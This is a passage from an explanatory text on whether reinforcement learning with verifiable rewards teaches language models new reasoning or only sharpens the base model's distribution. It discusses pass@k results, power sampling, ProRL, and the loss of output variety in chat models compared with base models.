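Reweighting cannot produce a response whose probability is zero, such as the labels that Jev ruled out. A language model's responses can also have zero probability, because software often discards the least likely tokens before sampling, for example by keeping only the top tokens that together hold 95% of the probability.

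For responses with a small positive probability, the obstacle is cost. If a model solves a problem with probability s, the chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is

1 − (1 − s)^n.

If each attempt succeeds with probability s, the first success takes 1/s attempts on average. With s = 1/10,000, the chance of at least one success is 63% within 10,000 attempts and 95% within about 30,000. Multiplying the weight of the correct solutions by 9,999 would raise their share to one half, but applying that factor requires some way of recognizing a correct solution or predicting which openings lead to one.

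RLVR has the same problem during training. It often samples eight solutions per problem, and when s = 1/10,000, at least one of them is correct only 0.08% of the time. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that standard RLVR tends to stay within what the base model can already solve, because it has no successful reasoning to reinforce when every attempt at a problem fails.

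### How base models catch up

To find out whether RLVR goes beyond its base model, researchers compare the two when each gets many attempts. The measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled solutions is correct. If a model produces n solutions to a problem and c are correct, an unbiased estimate for that problem is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With four solutions, one of them correct, three of the six possible pairs contain no correct solution, so pass@2 is 0.5.

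Average accuracy and pass@k can rank two models in opposite orders. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time, while a trained model solves one 90% of the time and never solves the other. With a single attempt on each problem, the trained model averages 45% and the base model 5%. With 256 attempts on each problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model solves only one.

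*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The table compares Qwen2.5-7B before and after GRPO on a test set from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level problems.

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
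| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Five other algorithms gave similar results after early training, with pass@256 between 67.0% and 69.7%. On AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems in at least one attempt. Its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes correct solutions easier to sample but doesn't give the model new ways of reasoning.

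Some correct AIME answers could be lucky guesses, since the answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999 and 256 uniformly random guesses would include the right one 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest AIME problems. They found a sound derivation for at least five of the seven problems the base model had solved, and for four of the six the trained model had solved. The curves looked similar in programming, where guessing is much harder because a solution has to pass a set of tests.

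The fall in pass@256 is not what an ideal reweighting would produce. If RLVR gave every correct response a weight w and every wrong one a weight of 1, the success rate s would become

ws / (ws + 1 − s),

which is larger than s whenever w is above 1 and s is between 0 and 1. No problem could become harder. With the weight of 22,000 from the earlier RLVR example, a success rate of 1/10,000 would rise to 69%. So when training loses problems, it has departed from the reward tilt, perhaps because all problems share the same parameters or because training sees only a few samples of each.

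Sharpening the base distribution can make a model fail on problems that the base model sometimes solves. If the base model gives a correct solution a probability of 10% and a wrong one 30%, raising both probabilities to the fourth power makes the wrong solution 81 times as likely as the correct one.

### Sampling from a sharpened base model

If RLVR mostly makes likely solutions more likely, much of its benefit should be achievable without training. Karan and Du (2025) tested this in *Reasoning with Sampling* by raising the base model's probability of each complete response to a power α = 4 and renormalizing.

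This is a temperature of 1/α applied to whole responses, so unlike a token temperature it takes account of what follows each token. Let s be the text so far, v a candidate for the next token and y the rest of the response. The sharpened distribution gives v a weight of

p(v|s)^α × Σ p(y|s,v)^α,

where the sum runs over all possible endings y. A token temperature of 1/α keeps only the first factor. The second is 1 if v leads to a single certain ending, and it shrinks as the probability spreads over more endings. With ten equally likely endings and α = 4, it is 1/1,000.

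Suppose a model opens a solution with "Let" 20% of the time and "Well" 80% of the time. After "Let" it always continues the same way, and after "Well" it continues in one of ten equally likely ways. At a temperature of one quarter, the probability of "Let" falls to 0.4%. Under the sharpened distribution over whole solutions, it rises to 80%, because the one solution that begins with "Let" is more likely than any that begins with "Well".

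Karan and Du avoid the intractable sum over endings with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which improves a draft by repeated rewriting:

1. Write a draft and pick a random position in it.
2. Rewrite everything after that position.
3. Keep or reject the new version, depending on how its probability compares with the old one's.
4. Repeat, extending the text block by block.

When the base model rewrites at its normal temperature, the new version always replaces the old one if it is at least as likely. At α = 4, a version half as likely as the old one replaces it one time in eight. With enough repetitions, the drafts follow the sharpened distribution. Karan and Du used ten rewrites per block and a low temperature for the rewriting, which took about nine times as many tokens as ordinary generation on MATH500. *Power-SMC* (2026) reports a different sampler for the same target that is 7 to 40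 times faster at comparable accuracy.

The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. GRPO training used problems like those in MATH500, but no programming problems (HumanEval) or science questions (GPQA).

| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low token temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Sharpened responses | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
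| GRPO | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

Sharpening whole responses achieved 87% of GRPO's gain on MATH500, and adjusting the token temperature alone achieved 67%. On HumanEval, sharpening whole responses beat GRPO without training or checking answers.

The method did much worse when Zhang and colleagues tested it, recovering only 18% to 27% of the gain from RLVR on MATH500 for three base models. Part of the difference arises because they measured the gain relative to a base model already sampled at a temperature of 0.6, whereas Karan and Du started from unsharpened sampling. Zhang and colleagues also trained their own RLVR models, which may have learned more.

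Sharpening brought no consistent gain on the harder AIME problems. With sharpening, Qwen3-4B scored 9.6% on the 2024 problems and 13.8% on the 2025 problems, compared with 16.7% and 13.3% when always taking the top token. The trained model scored 23% on both. The share of sharpened solutions that ended in repetition nearly doubled, to 13%. Language models assign very high probability to repetitive text, so a method that favours likely text may favour loops. The sampler may also have needed more rewrites for such long solutions, in which case the approximation is partly responsible.

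These results are consistent with the limits of sharpening, which helps only when the base model's most likely solutions are usually right.

### Whether longer training goes further

Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training could overtake the base model. NVIDIA's ProRL team argued that it can, at least in areas where the starting model is weak. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), an NVIDIA technical report, describes a long training run on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The run took about 16,000 GPU hours and covered mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. Average single-attempt scores rose by 14.7% in mathematics and by 54.8% on logic puzzles.

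The developers periodically replaced the reference model in the KL penalty with a recent copy of the model in training. Successive reward tilts can then multiply, so the final model can move much further from the starting model than a single penalty would allow. But the starting model had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, so the run is weak evidence of what a plain base model can reach.

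*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) tested ProRL's released models, with thousands of attempts on most questions. Of 3,404 questions, the second version and its starting model both solved 2,388, the second version alone solved 48, and the starting model alone solved 175. Chance explains some of these differences, since a model that solves a question once in n attempts on average will fail all n about 37% of the time. But chance alone would produce about as many gains as losses. Losses also outnumbered gains for the other seven trained models in the study.

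Whether the trained model kept its lead over many attempts varied by task. On a hard graph-colouring task, ProRL raised single-attempt accuracy from 12% to 96%, but the starting and trained models both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On a puzzle about counting animals' legs, it raised single-attempt accuracy from 4% to 28%, but with 1,024 attempts the starting model was ahead, 40% to 30%. On three other tasks, the trained model was still ahead at the largest number of attempts.

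In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue that a falling pass@256 can hide real progress. If a model gets one of eight attempts at a problem right, its success rate is probably around 1/8, so its pass@256 for that problem is indistinguishable from 1. Further training on that problem can't raise pass@256 but still makes the model's solutions less varied. In their run, later training raised average pass@1 on two benchmarks from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

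They then updated the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed. With no correct solutions to reinforce, the update could only make wrong ones less likely. Pass@256 still rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Ordinary training also made some problems solvable that the base model had failed 256 times, although more problems that the base model had solved were no longer solved. Failing 256 times doesn't prove that the base model could never solve a problem, but this objection is weaker against the selective training result.

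In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the base and trained models solved almost the same share of AIME problems with 256 attempts, 61.6% and 61.4%. The base model solved 67.5% when it used the trained model's token wherever the two disagreed. This lead is statistically significant over the trained model but not quite over the base model alone. The trained model's choices can therefore help even on problems it no longer solves by itself.

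As of late 2026, studies agree more on the measurements than on how to interpret them. RLVR makes some new problems practically solvable, but with standard methods the model usually loses more problems than it gains. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, attributes many of the conflicting findings to how well the starting model already fits the task. The ProRL results are consistent with this, since 39 of the 48 gains were outside mathematics. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) leans towards the reweighting view, concluding that RLVR changes the final output distribution and not the network's internal representations of arithmetic errors. Most of these experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters, so they do not establish a limit on what the much larger training runs at leading developers can achieve.

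Search reliably helps when correct solutions are rare. A program draws many solutions and checks each, so search benefits from the variety that RLVR tends to reduce. Training on solutions that the model did not write also reliably helps in these cases. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same dataset with either SFT or DAPO and tested it on Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems. With one attempt per problem, DAPO scored 40.8% and SFT 36.0%. With 256 attempts, SFT scored 66.9%, the base model 63.2%, and DAPO 55.1%. Yue and colleagues also found that a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions outscored its base model at every number of attempts.

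Even random changes to a model's weights can improve its performance. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, made thousands of such changes, kept the best versions of the model and had them vote on the answer. This method was competitive with GRPO, though part of the gain came from better formatting.

### Choices that should stay random

Some tasks have no single best answer. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) asked models for a random whole number from 0 to 10. They tested the 8 and 70 billion parameter base versions of Llama 3.1 and four chat versions of each. The base models' answers were fairly even, though 7 was already the most common. The chat models chose 7 far more often, and Meta's own chat version chose it most of the time. On a standard measure of distance from a uniform distribution, the chat models scored about ten or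 more times as high as the base models.

When asked for ten numbers in a row, the chat models avoided repeating numbers. Ten fair draws from eleven numbers contain about three repeats on average. The base models' sequences most often had three repeats, while the chat models' most often had none. Avoiding repeats made the overall frequencies more even, and some of the larger chat models looked more uniform than their base models by that measure, even though their sequences were less random.

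Chat models can do worse than base models at games that reward unpredictability. West and Potts had the models play rock-paper-scissors against a program that read their probabilities and countered the most likely move. A model therefore loses about as often as it makes its most likely move, and perfect play loses one third of the time. The larger base model lost 49% of rounds, while Meta's chat version lost 67%. In a hiding game with seven places, where perfect play loses 14% of the time, the base model lost 25% and the chat version lost 69%. The version trained with SFT alone was closer to the base model in both games, which suggests that preference tuning causes much of the increase in losses.

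People also judged the base models' poems the most original in a small contest, though chat models tended to write more pleasant ones. Lake and colleagues would reply that much of the diversity lost in tuning consists of poor responses. That defence works better for answers to questions than for random numbers, because one random number is as good as another.

Raising the temperature to fix this also makes irrelevant tokens more likely, because it flattens the distribution over the whole vocabulary. Suppose a chat model gives "7" a probability of 80%, splits 19.9% equally among the other ten numbers, and spreads the remaining 0.1% over 100,000 irrelevant tokens. The table shows the effect of different temperatures.

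| Temperature | Outputs that are numbers | Share of 7 among the numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 80% |
| 1.5 | 77% | 54% |
| 2 | 19% | 39% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 17% |

A fair share for 7 would be 9% of the numbers generated. At a temperature of 5, its share is still nearly twice that, and 998 of every 1,000 outputs are nonsense because there are 100,000 irrelevant tokens, even though each remains much less likely than any number. West and Potts report that the bias persists when they use temperature to account for differences in entropy.

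If the software first removes every token except the eleven numbers, a very high temperature gives a uniform choice. But then someone has to specify which tokens are valid and that they should be equally likely, so the model contributes nothing to the choice. Dividing the weight of "7" by 40 would also even out the numbers in this example, but applying that correction everywhere would affect questions that have a right answer. If the model gives "7" odds of 999 to 1 when asked how many days are in a week, the correction lowers them to 25 to 1, and the model gets the question wrong about 4% of the time.

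Variety among tokens is also a poor guide to variety among answers. Wu and colleagues found that ProRL training raised the average entropy of the model's next-token distributions from 0.44 to 0.52 but lowered the entropy of its final answers from 1.30 to 0.66. Yue and colleagues raised the temperature of RLVR models until their output entropy matched the base model's. Pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's.

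Newer models can lose variety too. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, tuned Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B for new kinds of text, using a larger model's responses as the preferred ones. This made the models much better at the new task but left their outputs with little variety.

The base model still has the broader distribution, so letting it make the open choices can restore variety. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, 16 solutions had an average of 15.6 different openings with the base model, 3.2 with the trained model, and 9.7 with the two combined. The combination was nearly as accurate as the trained model. Asking a chat model for several answers with probabilities also recovers some variety, as it did with jokes. The simplest way to get a random number is to have the model call a random number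 generator.
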